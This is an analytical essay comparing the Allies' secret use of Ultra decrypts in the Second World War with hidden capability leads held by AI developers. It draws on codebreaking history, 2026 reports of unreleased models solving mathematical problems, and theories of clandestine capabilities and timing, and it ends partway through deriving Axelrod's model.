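# Ultra and hidden leads in AI: where the comparison fails and which lessons still hold

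## What was Ultra, and how did the Allies use it without losing it?

Ultra was the Allied name during the Second World War for intelligence from reading the enemy's high-grade ciphers, above all those of the German Enigma machine. Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, read these ciphers at Bletchley Park, and American colleagues joined the work after the United States entered the war. The Germans kept using the ciphers until 1945 because they believed them safe. Ultra is the best-known modern case of a large technical lead that could last only while the other side did not know of it, which makes it a natural comparison for an AI developer or a state that has secretly pulled ahead of its rivals.

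Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley from 1939 to 1946 and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, a talk to computer scientists at Cambridge, Hinsley (1993) stressed how close Ultra came to failing. The Germans believed that nobody could break their machines, and he judged that they were almost right.

### Reading an Enigma message

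Enigma was a portable cipher machine. When the operator pressed a key, a current ran through three wired wheels, returned through them by another path and lit a lamp under a different letter. The wheels moved as he typed, so the same letter came out differently the next time, and a plugboard at the front swapped ten pairs of letters on the way in and out. A receiving operator whose machine was set up the same way typed in the cipher text and read off the German.

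Enigma's security rested on the setting, or key, which every network changed daily. For an army or air force machine, the key sheet named three wheels out of a stock of five, in a fixed order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possibilities. The wheels could start in 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions, and there are about 151 trillion ways to join ten pairs of letters on the plugboard. Multiplying these gives roughly 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. A captured machine was therefore not much use by itself, and the Germans had planned on losing some. They thought it impossible for anyone to read many keys, day after day. At one point they ran about fifty separate Enigma networks, each with its own key, and the codebreakers had to start again every midnight.

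Mathematicians at the Polish Cipher Bureau were the first to break Enigma. They worked out the wiring of its wheels in the early 1930s and later built a searching machine, the forerunner of Bletchley's. By 1937, according to the historian Harold Deutsch in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* (1977), they could for a time read three-quarters of all Enigma messages. In 1938 the Germans changed the system. Among other things, they increased the stock of wheels from three to five, which raised the number of possible wheel orders from 6 to 60, and the Polish machine was no longer adequate. In late July 1939, five weeks before the German invasion, the Poles met British and French codebreakers near Warsaw and gave them their methods and replicas of Enigma.

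Bletchley's own machine, the Bombe, came from Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, both Cambridge mathematicians. It worked from guesses about what a message contained. In outline:

1. A codebreaker picked a phrase that a message probably contained, because German signals were full of stock wording. Bletchley called such a phrase a crib. *Wetterbericht*, "weather report", would do.
2. Enigma could never turn a letter into itself. So the codebreaker slid the crib along the cipher text and threw out every position where a letter stood against the same letter. With thirteen letters, chance alone rules out about 40% of the positions, since (25/26)¹³ is about 0.6.
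3. Each surviving position gave a set of letter pairs: at this keystroke W became K, at the next E became R, and so on. The Bombe ran through the 17,576 wheel positions for one wheel order after another. At each it assumed a plugboard partner for one letter and followed the consequences through the other pairs. A wrong setting soon produced a contradiction, with one letter plugged to two others, and the machine moved on. In this way it disposed of the 151 trillion plugboard arrangements without trying them one by one.
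4. Where no contradiction appeared, the machine stopped. Staff tried that setting by hand, and if German came out they had the key.

From then until midnight, Bletchley could read that network's messages as fast as radio operators took them down. Hinsley recalled that the highest-priority keys were usually broken by breakfast.

For the army and navy keys, he said, the British had to capture material before the Bombe could be effective. In May 1941 the Royal Navy took code books and daily settings from a German weather ship and a submarine, and for about two months, Deutsch writes, the British read the entire radio traffic between the German navy and its ships. A second family of ciphers, which Bletchley called Fish, protected teleprinter links between Berlin and the senior commanders. The British built Colossus, the first operational electronic computer, to attack those ciphers.

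### A narrow advantage

Ultra covered only messages that the enemy sent by radio in ciphers Bletchley had broken. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, a lecture at King's College London, judged that an Enigma message was of no use after a week and a Fish message not much use after a month. He also notes that the German forces in France communicated mostly by land-line until the end of 1943, so the Allies had no Ultra on how strong the defenders of France were likely to be. For the first 48 hours after the Normandy landings, there was no Ultra about the German army.

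Even when the Allies could read an order, they could not be sure what would happen. In early 1941 the British commander in the Middle East knew from Ultra that Berlin had told Rommel to wait until May to attack. Rommel attacked in March. In May the British had full details of the German plan to invade Crete but still lost the island.

A change of procedure could also cut off the intelligence, often for reasons unrelated to suspicion. Bletchley solved German army keys in September 1941 but had lost them again by early December, a few weeks before Rommel's next offensive. A fourth wheel added to the U-boats' machine kept Bletchley from reading their traffic for most of 1942. The Italian army, navy and air force introduced new code books in 1940, and the British could not read messages encoded with them. Hinsley found it ironic that old-fashioned code books had stayed secure when the clever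 machine had not. He thought that if the Germans had received any confirmation that their system was unsafe, repairing it would have been "not easy but not impossible".

That last judgement was the main reason for the secrecy. The Allies' lead was fragile because, if Germany had believed its ciphers were compromised, it could have fixed them without matching Colossus or training its own Turing.

### From Bletchley to the general

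Radio stations intercepted enemy signals and passed them to Bletchley Park, where the work was divided among wooden huts. Hut 6 broke the German army and air force keys. Hut 3 repaired garbled text, translated it, worked out what it meant and decided who should receive it. It mostly reported facts and left ministries and field staffs to forecast what the enemy would do. Two other huts handled naval signals, and the Admiralty ran its own service to ships.

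Early in the war, the British disguised Bletchley's intelligence as reports from fictional secret agents. John Tiltman, one of Bletchley's senior men, recalled how readers responded in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence), a document from USCIB, the American board that coordinated codebreaking after the war. Some readers knew the true source and used the reports properly. Others guessed it and were a danger because nobody could hold them to any rules. The rest threw the reports away as the invention of scoundrels. The British had dropped the disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons.

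Special Liaison Units, small teams of cipher and signals staff stationed at each headquarters that received Ultra, delivered the messages. There were about fifty units by the end of the war. They answered to the head of the codebreaking agency, not to the local commander. Messages reached them over their own radio links in ciphers that nobody else used. A US Army review, written after the German surrender and now in the records of the National Security Agency, describes the routine in the American commands. The unit normally delivered messages four times a day and the most urgent ones at once. An officer signed for each message, used it, and then destroyed it or returned it for destruction.

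In American headquarters that officer was usually an "Ultra representative", one of 28 men the War Department had carefully chosen. Most were lawyers in civilian life. Each kept his maps in a guarded tent or van, briefed the general for fifteen to thirty minutes every morning, and used a false job title such as "Russian Liaison" to deflect questions.

Few people could attend such a briefing. The regulations that took effect on 1 April 1944 named recipients by post. In an American field army these were the army commander, his chief of staff and the heads of intelligence and operations, plus the commander of the air force and his chief of staff. Nobody below army level received Ultra unless a corps was fighting independently. Each recipient read the rules and signed a statement that he understood the penalties for talking, during the war or after it. He lost access when he left the post, and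 his superiors were to keep him out of jobs in which the enemy might capture him. Commanders could ask to add recipients, and USCIB records additions at the US Third Army and the Ninth Air Force. The rules don't give a total number of recipients.

Everyone below that line got Ultra only in altered form, as reworded orders or as a staff officer's shrewd guess. The representative also read the ordinary intelligence summaries before they went out and struck out whatever he knew from Ultra to be wrong. The Americans never told the French army that fought under their command in 1944 and 1945 about Ultra, for example. For about six months the French protested indignantly that American estimates put the enemy at about a quarter of the French army's size, when the French reckoned the enemy was four times as strong. The French eventually came to trust the American figures, without learning where they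 came from.

Security rules slowed the handling of Ultra messages. Units with army headquarters had to use one-time pads, sheets of random key that clerks used once and burned, because the enemy had nearly overrun such headquarters in North Africa. A station with a cipher machine could handle at least three times as many messages with the same staff. By 1944 the danger had mostly passed, and the American review called the pad rule costly and, in some cases, entirely arbitrary.

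### No action traceable to Ultra alone

Keeping the Ultra documents secret was easier than hiding their use. If a convoy turned aside just before an ambush, or a bomber reached a fuel dump on the day the fuel arrived, the enemy could guess that the Allies were reading its messages, even without a leak.

The 1944 regulations required commanders to disguise any action based on Ultra, so that the enemy could not conclude from the action that Ultra alone lay behind it. Commanders could not risk the source for "momentary tactical advantage". No one could attack a specific target known from Ultra without air or ground reconnaissance as well. Orders to units not cleared for Ultra could not include the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship, if that information came from Ultra. Pilots could be told only details that an ordinary source might have supplied.

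The rule against acting on Ultra alone still let commanders use it, provided they supplied a second explanation that was good enough by itself, so that the enemy never needed to look for the real one. In the Mediterranean, where decrypts gave the sailing times of the ships that supplied Rommel, an aircraft or submarine had to sight every ship before an attack. The British placed the scout where it would see the ship, without telling the scout's crew why, and made sure that the enemy intercepted its sighting signal.

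A cover of this kind can explain each sinking, but the sinkings can still look suspicious together because such frequent luck is unlikely. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians explained the losses by crediting the British with 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when there were 25, and with a large reconnaissance force on Malta, which had three aircraft. He gave these numbers from memory while answering an audience question. His account is believable enough, since an enemy who is sure his ciphers are secure will inflate every other estimate before he doubts them.

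Ultra was harder to hide in the Atlantic, where the British used it mainly to steer convoys away from U-boats. Scouting planes could not serve as a cover story for a submarine finding nothing. As the Germans sent more submarines to sea, the submarines saw fewer convoys. So the British told their airmen, if captured, to spread false stories of a radar that could find a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away, and the Germans believed them.

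The NSA records contain some examples of the rule working. One morning in the last phase of the war, a decrypt placed a large concentration of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The American air command ordered a visual reconnaissance that included the area, the pilot reported what he saw, and fighter-bombers claimed more than 400 vehicles by evening. In March 1945 the Ninth Air Force learned from a decrypt that two factories made all the medium howitzer shells for the Western Front. It flattened both within hours and bombed two or more similar targets nearby as cover. But the same review also describes the strain. Commanders who had to answer for success or failure in battle found the temptation to use Ultra without cover "well-nigh irresistible at times", and daily reminders did not entirely cure it. The representatives agreed that perfect security was impossible. The rule also loosened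 as the Allies grew stronger, because once their aircraft were attacking villages behind the German lines every day, an attack on one more needed no explanation.

### Cape Matapan, March 1941

The naval battle off Cape Matapan, at the southern tip of mainland Greece, came three years before those regulations and shows the method at its simplest. In late March 1941 the Italian fleet planned a sweep against the British convoys carrying troops to Greece. A few German and Italian decrypts warned Admiral Andrew Cunningham, who commanded the British fleet at Alexandria, that something was about to happen and roughly when. Hinsley holds that this warning made the victory possible. Cunningham had hundreds of miles to cover, and if he had waited for an ordinary sighting, he would probably have arrived after the Italians had gone home.

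Cunningham could not sail straight to the Italians without risking the secret that the British were reading their messages. So a flying boat first searched the stretch of sea where the decrypts suggested they would be. On 27 March it found a group of cruisers, and the Italians saw it overhead, which gave them another explanation for what the British did next. By his own later account, Cunningham also tried to mislead the spies in Alexandria. He went ashore that afternoon with his golf clubs and an overnight bag, in view of the Japanese consul, then slipped back aboard and took the fleet out after dark.

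On the 28th, aircraft from a British carrier damaged the Italian battleship and, towards evening, stopped a heavy cruiser. The Italians sent ships back to help the cruiser. That night British battleships, guided by radar, caught the returning ships at close range, and by morning Italy had lost three heavy cruisers, two destroyers and about 2,300 men. The British lost one aircraft and its crew.

Ultra put the fleet in the right waters on the right day. A carrier, a radar set and an Italian misjudgement, rather than the decrypts, allowed the fleet to stop the cruiser and find the rescuers in the dark. The flying boat was good cover because it really did find the enemy; only the apparent reason for its being there was false.

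### How large it was, and how much it mattered

Bletchley's staff, which included many signallers and clerks as well as codebreakers, grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the beginning of 1944, and had not yet peaked. By Hinsley's count, they produced 30,000 Enigma and Fish decrypts a month, rising to 90,000. His figures for the main Italian machine cipher are inconsistent. In his London lecture he gave the peak as 4,000 decrypts in July 1942, but in his Cambridge talk he gave it as 2,000 a day, about fifteen times as many. The London figure is safer to use because he dated it and gave a starting figure of 600 a year earlier.

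Ultra intelligence began to flow on this scale only in the summer of 1941, and Britain had survived until then with little help from it. Hinsley argues that Ultra shortened the war by "not less than two years and probably by four years" but did not win it, because Germany was going to lose once the Soviet Union had withstood the first German offensives and the United States had entered the war.

Hinsley's argument begins in the second half of 1941, when Ultra let convoys avoid the U-boats. Average sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month to 120,000, even though more submarines were at sea, and this saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships. In the summer of 1942 decrypts helped the Allies deprive Rommel of fuel and, Hinsley argues, kept him out of Cairo. Ultra then contributed heavily to the defeat of the U-boats in the spring of 1943. Without Ultra, he reasons, the Allies would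 have either spent at least another year in North Africa or turned to France with the Atlantic still in dispute. Either way, they would not have landed in Normandy in 1944. He thought 1946 the earliest realistic date, by which time the Germans would have finished their coastal defences and been firing rockets at Britain.

Each step in Hinsley's estimate is reasonable, and most rest on records of who received which decrypt and what he then did. The total is much weaker, because every delay in the chain assumes that the Allies would have found no substitute, such as more escorts or a different strategy, and the errors add up. Hinsley also left out the atomic bomb as too speculative, though when a listener at Cambridge raised it, he agreed that the chances of its use on Germany in his longer war were "quite high". The bomb was ready in the summer of 1945, and it is hard to believe that the war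 would have lasted three or four years beyond that.

Others have put the effect lower. Deutsch quotes David Kahn, the historian of codebreaking, who called intelligence a secondary factor and thought the Allies' manpower and industry would have won the war even with the worst intelligence against the best. John Ferris wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, the successor to the Bletchley agency, with wide access to its secret files. In the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, a report on his 2020 book, he agrees that Bletchley hastened victory but doubts that it did so by as much as some earlier estimates. He adds that Germany had the better of the codebreaking contest early in the war because British communications were so insecure. None of them denies that Ultra changed particular campaigns between 1941 and 1944, which is much better established than any estimate of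 how many years it saved.

### Silence until 1974

The recipients kept their promise of secrecy for almost thirty years after the war, so historians knew what had happened but not that Ultra was one of the causes. Official reports and generals' memoirs recorded the sunken tankers and the convoys that got through, but the writers either did not know about Ultra or could not mention it. When David Kahn published his large history of codebreaking in 1967, he listed no Western success against Enigma and thought "Ultra" was another name for the American reading of Japanese ciphers.

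The first full breach of secrecy came from France in 1973, when Gustave Bertrand, who had run the French side of the work with the Poles, published a book on Ultra. Almost nobody in Britain or America noticed, which Deutsch attributes to their indifference to anything in a foreign language. A year later F. W. Winterbotham, a retired RAF officer who had organised the Special Liaison Units, published *The Ultra Secret* in English. Deutsch called the result the most sweeping sensation that a historical revelation had yet caused. Winterbotham, writing largely from memory, claimed that Ultra had guided Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain in 1940. Deutsch, writing in 1977 before the documents were open, took this claim seriously, though only tentatively. The British government began to release the decrypts that same year. Hinsley, who had access to the records, later wrote of the claims about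 the Battle of Britain that "there is no substance to them".

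## What is a hidden lead in AI, and why is it compared with Ultra?

A hidden lead in AI is an advantage in capability over rivals who do not know that it exists, how large it is or what it consists of. A company or a state can gain one without any conspiracy, because developers train a model, then test it and use it themselves for months before they sell it. During those months, their best model is better than any that outsiders can try. Delaney and Acharya called such models the hidden frontier in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary on why companies hold them back.

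The gap between a company's internal model and its public one is easy to mistake for the lead itself. Suppose firms A and B both sell models that score 50 on some test. A has a model in its laboratory that scores 60, and B has one that scores 58. A's internal model is 10 points ahead of what the public sees but only 2 points ahead of B. If B assumes that A holds back about as much as B does, it will put A at 58 and conclude that the two are level, so those 2 points are hidden. In general, write *a* and *b* for the two firms' best internal models and *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ for their released ones. B's estimate of A's lead is *r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ, and it is wrong by

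(*a* − *r*ₐ) − (*b* − *r*ᵦ),

which is the difference between what the two firms hold back. On that assumption, two equally secretive firms hide nothing about the lead from each other, however much they hide from everyone else. Nearly all the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about the gap between internal and released models, and it tells us much less about who is ahead of whom.

### What a developer can hide

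A developer with a better model can hide that the model exists, how good it is, how engineers made it, and what the company uses it for. Bletchley hid the same four things about its codebreaking from the Germans. AI companies mostly announce one or two of them and keep the rest secret.

Outsiders know only about secret AI models whose existence has since been revealed. In May 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a disproof of a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

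In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had an unreleased research version of Claude, but outsiders could not tell how good it was. Anthropic announced that the model had written a paper on the distribution of prime numbers. The paper was a by-product of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the primes are spread. Claude had failed to prove it, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On 15 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had a proof, which he had found with a research version of Claude. He asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because Anthropic was about to list its shares, and he published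 it on 20 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives this chronology.

The proof appears to be correct. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and it ran to 17 million lines. Within a day independent mathematicians had put it through several separate checking programs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that it can only be wrong if all of those programs have unnoticed bugs at once. The groups that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics also certified the statement, which matters because a flawless proof of the wrong sentence would be worthless. On 25 November a team at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo found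 no errors in it, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). (Alpöge's claim that the written proof filled 250,000 pages was a joke, for which he apologised.)

Human understanding is further off. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, welcomed the announcement as historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) and expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. It has not decided whether to pay.

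Outsiders had not expected this result. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had put the chance of another of the institute's prize problems being solved by the end of the year at 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of this one might come in 2050. But the result seems to have surprised Alpöge too, who wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so the outsiders' surprise doesn't show that Anthropic was withholding knowledge. A developer may not know how good its own model is until somebody tries it on the right problem.

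**Ability.** OpenAI has shown what a model could do while hiding how it made the model. In the summer of 2025 it said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded the proofs. OpenAI described the model as a general reasoner, not trained specifically for the contest. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of such claims, asked how its design differed from earlier models, what it had learned from and what each problem had cost. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI revealed none of this. Its next public model, GPT-5, came out in early August, and Delaney and Acharya noted at the end of that month that the contest model would not be released for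 months.

OpenAI did much the same on a larger scale in October 2026. In September it had said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not name them, and some mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation in which it had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it also disclosed the average computing used per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. It withheld the prompts and the model's name.

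Such omissions also make the ability harder to judge. OpenAI says that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), but outsiders cannot test that without the prompts and the model. The manuscripts are also uneven. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after someone found a sign error (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026).

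Facts about training can also come out separately. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's internal scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These scores don't show what a model can do or what the company does with it.

**Use.** A company that announces one use of a model need not mention the others. In late July 2026 Anthropic described how it had used Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had spent $100,000 on the computing and had quoted some of its prompts. Nobody at Bletchley would have published a finding of that kind, but the announcement still didn't tell readers what else the model was doing that month. In another case from Delaney and Acharya, Google's engineers use an internal-only coding assistant called "Gemini for Google".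 This use is public knowledge, but outsiders cannot try the assistant, so they cannot say how good it is.

### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, the news site Axios published a much broader claim about unreleased models. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

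Mills names none of these people and gives no measurements. "Far more powerful" could mean a few months of ordinary progress or something without precedent. Both people who fear a technology and people who own shares in it have a reason to describe it as powerful. The mathematical results give her sources some independent support, since unreleased models at both companies had by then done things that no public model was known to have done. But a computer can check answers in mathematics, and good results there don't establish an equal gap in work such as running a company or designing a chip.

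Neither company denied the gap. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed a stage of training a recent model to improve security. Both companies were still releasing models. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week earlier, but that these were not the systems under debate.

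If Mills's sources are right, two rival firms have large internal gaps at the same time. This is weaker evidence of a hidden lead than it looks, because both gaps (*a* − *r*ₐ and *b* − *r*ᵦ in the example above) could be large even if the two firms were level. After 24 November, it was also publicly known that strong internal models existed, though their size and nature were still secret.

### Who expects hidden leads

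Delaney and Acharya wrote before any of the 2026 cases, and their argument is mostly about competition. A company has good reasons to hold a model back for a few months to test it. Once the model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, the company has a second reason to hold it back, because selling it would help competitors catch up. The better the model is at AI research, the stronger this reason becomes. Delaney and Acharya therefore expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, and some important systems never to be released. They consider the hidden frontier America's greatest technological advantage but also a vulnerability, because a thief who wanted the most advanced model would have to steal the internal one.

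Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds one to keep it secret for some months, known only to a few teams, the leadership and the security staff, while using it to build more powerful successors. He guessed that companies already typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. The leaders would fear that news of AGI might cause a public backlash, make competitors race harder, or lead the government to shut them down. He still expects them to tell the White House, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who was already in on it would treat the whistleblower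 as a traitor.

Kokotajlo expects the secret to be kept from citizens, legislators and perhaps competitors, but not from the main foreign rival. He thinks the Chinese government will find out even if the American public does not, and notes that Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb project than the US Congress did. He also thinks the secrecy would be bad, because too few people would be checking whether the system was safe, and those few would hold unprecedented power.

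Events in 2026 fit half of these expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic held back their strongest models but advertised them, and Alpöge announced his proof five days after he found it. I'd be careful about reading much into that, though, because a company can publish a proof without giving away the model that found it, and a famous proof brings prestige.

A company whose unreleased model was unusually good at AI research would have much less to gain from saying so. Only cases that became public can be counted.

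### Who compares them with Bletchley

The defence analyst Robbin Laird (2026), in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, sees Bletchley as an early form of the present competition in AI. Each side adapted to the other, and the organisation around the machines mattered more than any one machine. He compares Ultra's secrecy with that of proprietary model weights (the trained parameters of a model), guarded training data and classified applications. Unlike Bletchley, in his account, today's states and firms also want to profit from selling AI widely. He warns against concluding from Bletchley that a single secret capability can win a war, which fits what Kahn and Ferris thought of Ultra.

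Laird describes the resemblances between Ultra and a hidden AI lead but does not ask whether they are close enough to justify the comparison. A change in German procedure could suddenly leave Bletchley unable to read enemy messages, and Laird does not consider whether an AI developer would lose anything comparable if a rival learned of its model.

Explicit comparisons like his appear to be uncommon. Kokotajlo's historical model is the Manhattan Project, and Delaney and Acharya's is the nuclear power industry after Three Mile Island. But the underlying reasoning is common. People who argue that a developer should keep its best model to itself, use it quietly and let rivals underestimate it are recommending roughly what the Allies did with Ultra, whether or not they mention it.

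### When a lesson carries over

Philosophers of science have worked out when an argument from analogy is good. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse used the example of a gas pictured as a crowd of billiard balls. She called the properties that balls and molecules share, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy. Properties that only one of them has, such as the balls' colour, belong to the negative analogy. The properties nobody has yet compared make up the neutral analogy, and they make a model useful because they suggest what to look for next.

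Most similarities between two cases are irrelevant to whether an analogy holds, so counting them isn't enough. Colossus and a modern data centre are both computers, for example, but nothing about secrecy follows from that. Paul Bartha argues in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) that a good analogical argument must meet two conditions. In the familiar case, the features the two cases share must be clearly connected to the conclusion one wants to transfer. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no difference between the cases that would break it.

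A lesson from Ultra carries over to AI only if the feature that made it true of Ultra is also present in the AI case. For example, commanders needed a second explanation for any action based on a decrypt. This was a good rule because the Germans could have repaired their ciphers if they had realised the Allies were reading their messages. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer only if rivals could cancel its advantage in a similar way once they knew of it. Otherwise the rule may still be wise, but it needs a separate justification.

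Five features of Ultra do most of the work in explaining how the Allies kept it and used it.

| Feature | How it stood with Ultra | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on secrecy | It worked only while the Germans trusted their ciphers | Cover stories, and the ban on acting on Ultra alone |
| Narrowness | It gave the contents of enemy messages and nothing else | Why a few officers at each headquarters could make good use of it |
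| No compounding | The codebreakers had to find new keys every day, and reading messages did little to build the next machine | Why holding back on one occasion cost little beyond that occasion |
| Little economic trace | It had no customers and sold no product, and its staff was tiny beside the armies it served | Why the silence of the staff could keep it hidden |
| One controlling authority | A single British agency ran it, under rules the Americans shared | Why the same restrictions could bind everyone who received it |

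## Is an AI lead lost once a rival learns of it?

An army would like to keep a better tank secret, but the tank's armour and gun still work after the enemy hears of it. Ultra would have stopped working if Germany had learned of it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) use this contrast to define a clandestine capability, which may not work at all once the adversary knows of it, because it relies on a weakness that the adversary can remove.

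Ultra is an extreme case even among clandestine capabilities, because suspicion alone could have led the Germans to change their ciphers. Whether an AI lead is more like Ultra or the tank depends on what a rival could do after learning of it.

### What states hide and what they show

Green and Long take their title from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the Americans launch a nuclear attack, but it has not told anyone, so the machine deters nobody. A state with a clandestine capability is in a worse position, because the film's machine would have worked just as well after an announcement. If the state says nothing, it gets no deterrence. If it claims to have the capability, the adversary may not believe it. If it demonstrates the capability, the adversary learns what to repair.

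Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states in long peacetime competitions will sometimes reveal clandestine capabilities, because showing strength can bring political gains. Most earlier scholars had concluded that states would nearly always hide them. Green and Long think the choice depends mainly on whether the state has another way of doing the same job and how well the adversary could respond. Long explained the reasoning in *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, which published the article. A state should be most willing to reveal a capability that is one of several and that the adversary would need years to counter. It should hide a unique one that the adversary could counter quickly. In mixed cases, it has to estimate how long the adversary would take to counter the capability.

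Two of their examples date from the early 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING, which would have interfered with Soviet command of its forces, including nuclear ones. Washington kept it secret, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. But in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released American intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The Americans had other sources, and new procedures and encryption would have been very expensive and disruptive for the Soviet air defence forces. Those intercepts closely resemble Ultra, so eavesdropping does not always stop working once the other side learns of it. Ultra was vulnerable to discovery because Germany could have repaired its ciphers with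 tolerable expense and disruption.

A weakness can also become easier or harder for a rival to fix while the capability that exploits it stays much the same. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy told the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay in protected waters near home. The Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. By the 1980s they were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever they learned, and American admirals talked openly in Congress about submarine tracking.

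A state can also reveal only part of a secret. Holmes (2020), a professor at the US Naval War College, points out in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, that a navy can show it can hit ships at a certain distance and still hide the technical data. In the 1980s the Americans seem to have done this with radar-evading aircraft, letting the Soviets learn that the aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. Green and Long's evidence for the deception comes partly from a CIA man who helped to run it, so it should be treated with some caution. They also quote a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering the aircraft.

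An AI developer can reveal what its model can do without revealing how. OpenAI published its mathematical results but withheld the prompts and the model's name, and nobody could take away the model's ability by reading the proofs. Bletchley could not have done this, because the fact that their messages were being read was all the Germans needed to know to protect them.

The political scientists David Allison and Stephen Herzog replied to the article in *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange on technological diffusion that also includes Green and Long. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to others, is a different danger from repair. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, 2024) notes that an adversary who learns of a system too early can copy it or design a countermeasure. With Ultra, the Allies feared the countermeasure, because a new German cipher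 would have ended Ultra, while a German copy of the Bombe would have been a nuisance. Diffusion matters more for AI than it did for Bletchley, because a rival usually cannot switch off a better model but may be able to build one like it.

Keeping Ultra secret also had little downside in wartime. Long says that a state in a war for survival simply uses what it has. He doubts the value of revealing a secret in a crisis, because the adversary can back down, repair its weakness and return two years later. Jensen sees more use for it and says it can take the place of military pressure, discourage a reckless rival, or make up for a setback in another war. They disagree partly because they have different kinds of capability in mind. Jensen's leading examples include hypersonic missiles, which, like tanks, still work after the other side has seen them.

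AI developers compete mostly in peacetime, and a lead that others know about can bring customers, investors and recruits. Bletchley had nothing to gain from publicity until the war was over.

### When to use an advantage that use may destroy

A state with a fragile advantage also has to decide when to use it. *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, a 1979 paper by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, models this decision and includes cracked codes among the resources that a state risks revealing whenever it uses them. *Timing of cyber conflict*, by Axelrod and Rumen Iliev (2014), adapts the model to attacks on computer systems.

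In each period the holder of the advantage faces a stake *s*, the amount it would gain by using the advantage now. It knows today's stake but only the odds of future ones. It picks a threshold *T* and uses the advantage whenever *s* is at least *T*. The other quantities are:

- *p*, the chance that the stake reaches *T*, and *G*, the average stake when it does;
- *S*, the stealth, or the chance that the advantage still works next period if the holder uses it now;
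- *P*, the persistence, or the chance that it still works next period if the holder leaves it alone;
- *w*, the discount, or how much a gain next period is worth relative to one now.

Let *V* be the value of having the advantage at the start of a period, before the stake is known. With probability *p* the holder uses it, gains *G* on average, and keeps an advantage worth *wV* with probability *S*. With probability 1 − *p* it waits, gains nothing, and keeps the advantage with probability *P*. So

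*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*,

and collecting the terms in *V* gives

*V* = *pG* / (1 − *wpS* − *w*(1 − *p*)*P*).

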